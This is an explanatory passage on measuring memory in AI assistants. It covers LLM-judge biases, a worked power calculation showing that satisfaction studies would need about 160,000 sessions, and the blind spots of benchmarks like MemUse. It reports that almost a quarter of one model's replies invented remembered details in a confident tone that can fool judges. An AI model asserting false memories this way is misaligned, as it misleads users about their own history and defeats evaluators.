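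Comparisons between models are most vulnerable to a judge's bias toward its own model family. MemUse's judge, an OpenAI model, found memory in 52% of GPT-5.5's replies and 37% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and this bias could account for some of that gap. Comparisons between memory systems are safer when the same model writes all the replies, as in the test by Jia and colleagues, because any bias toward that model applies to every system.

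The effect of a confident tone is harder to control for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for an authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong, among the known biases of LLM judges. An agent that writes "As you told me in March, you can't eat gluten" sounds as if it remembers, even if the user actually mentioned a nut allergy. Almost a quarter of GPT-4.1-mini's replies in MemUse contained invented details of this kind. A judge should be harder to fool if it first lists what the reply claims to remember and then checks each claim against the history, instead of giving an overall impression.

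### Why satisfaction would take 160,000 sessions

User satisfaction avoids these biases and is closer to what developers ultimately care about. But it is hard to use because in most sessions memory never visibly matters.

A calculation with MemUse's figures shows how severe this is. Suppose that memory matters in 3.5% of sessions and that a reply which shows it raises satisfaction in such a session by 0.56 standard deviations. Suppose also that a new agent succeeds 50 points more often than the old one. That would be a very large improvement, about the gap between GPT-4.1-mini with Luke's original instructions and GPT-5.5 with the revised ones. The average gain over all sessions is:

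0.035 × 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.0098 standard deviations

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs this many independent ratings:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0098² ≈ 163,000

Luke's users averaged 47 sessions in four months, so each agent would need about 3,500 users over four months. The actual deployment had about 180 usable sessions per memory condition, which was too few to detect a benefit of this size, so its flat satisfaction scores do not rule one out.

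The calculation treats an observed association as causal. The true effect could be zero, and then no number of sessions would reveal a benefit. If the effect were half the assumed size, detecting it would take four times as many sessions, or about 650,000.

The 3.5% may be too low because it includes only sessions with explicit signals of memory. If memory mattered in 20% of sessions, about 5,000 ratings per agent would be enough.

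Analysing only the sessions in which memory matters removes the dilution. The expected gain in those sessions is 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28 standard deviations, for which the same formula gives 200 sessions per agent. Finding 200 such sessions would still require about 5,700 sessions in total, but that is 29 times fewer than before. This is why researchers select memory moments instead of averaging over whole conversations. A benchmark such as MemUse replays the same moments for every agent, so researchers don't have to wait for new ones. But users don't rate the replayed replies, so a judge must score them instead.

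The moments selected for MemUse leave out messages like the cake request, so an agent could score well and still handle such requests badly. The score also does not measure how often a user will benefit, because researchers choose how many moments to include.

Scoring only the selected moments also misses harm in other sessions. Suppose the new agent also brings up irrelevant memories, and this lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations in the other 96.5% of sessions. The overall loss would be about 0.0097 standard deviations, enough to cancel nearly all of the gain, yet the agent would still score much better on the selected moments. Judges could catch the more obvious cases without 160,000 ratings by checking a sample of ordinary sessions for unwanted memories.

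Replayed moments also come from conversations with a different agent from the one being tested. People who found that Luke forgot things may have stopped referring to the past or started repeating the details themselves. They might refer to earlier sessions more often and more briefly with an agent that remembered well, but the benchmark would not include those harder messages.
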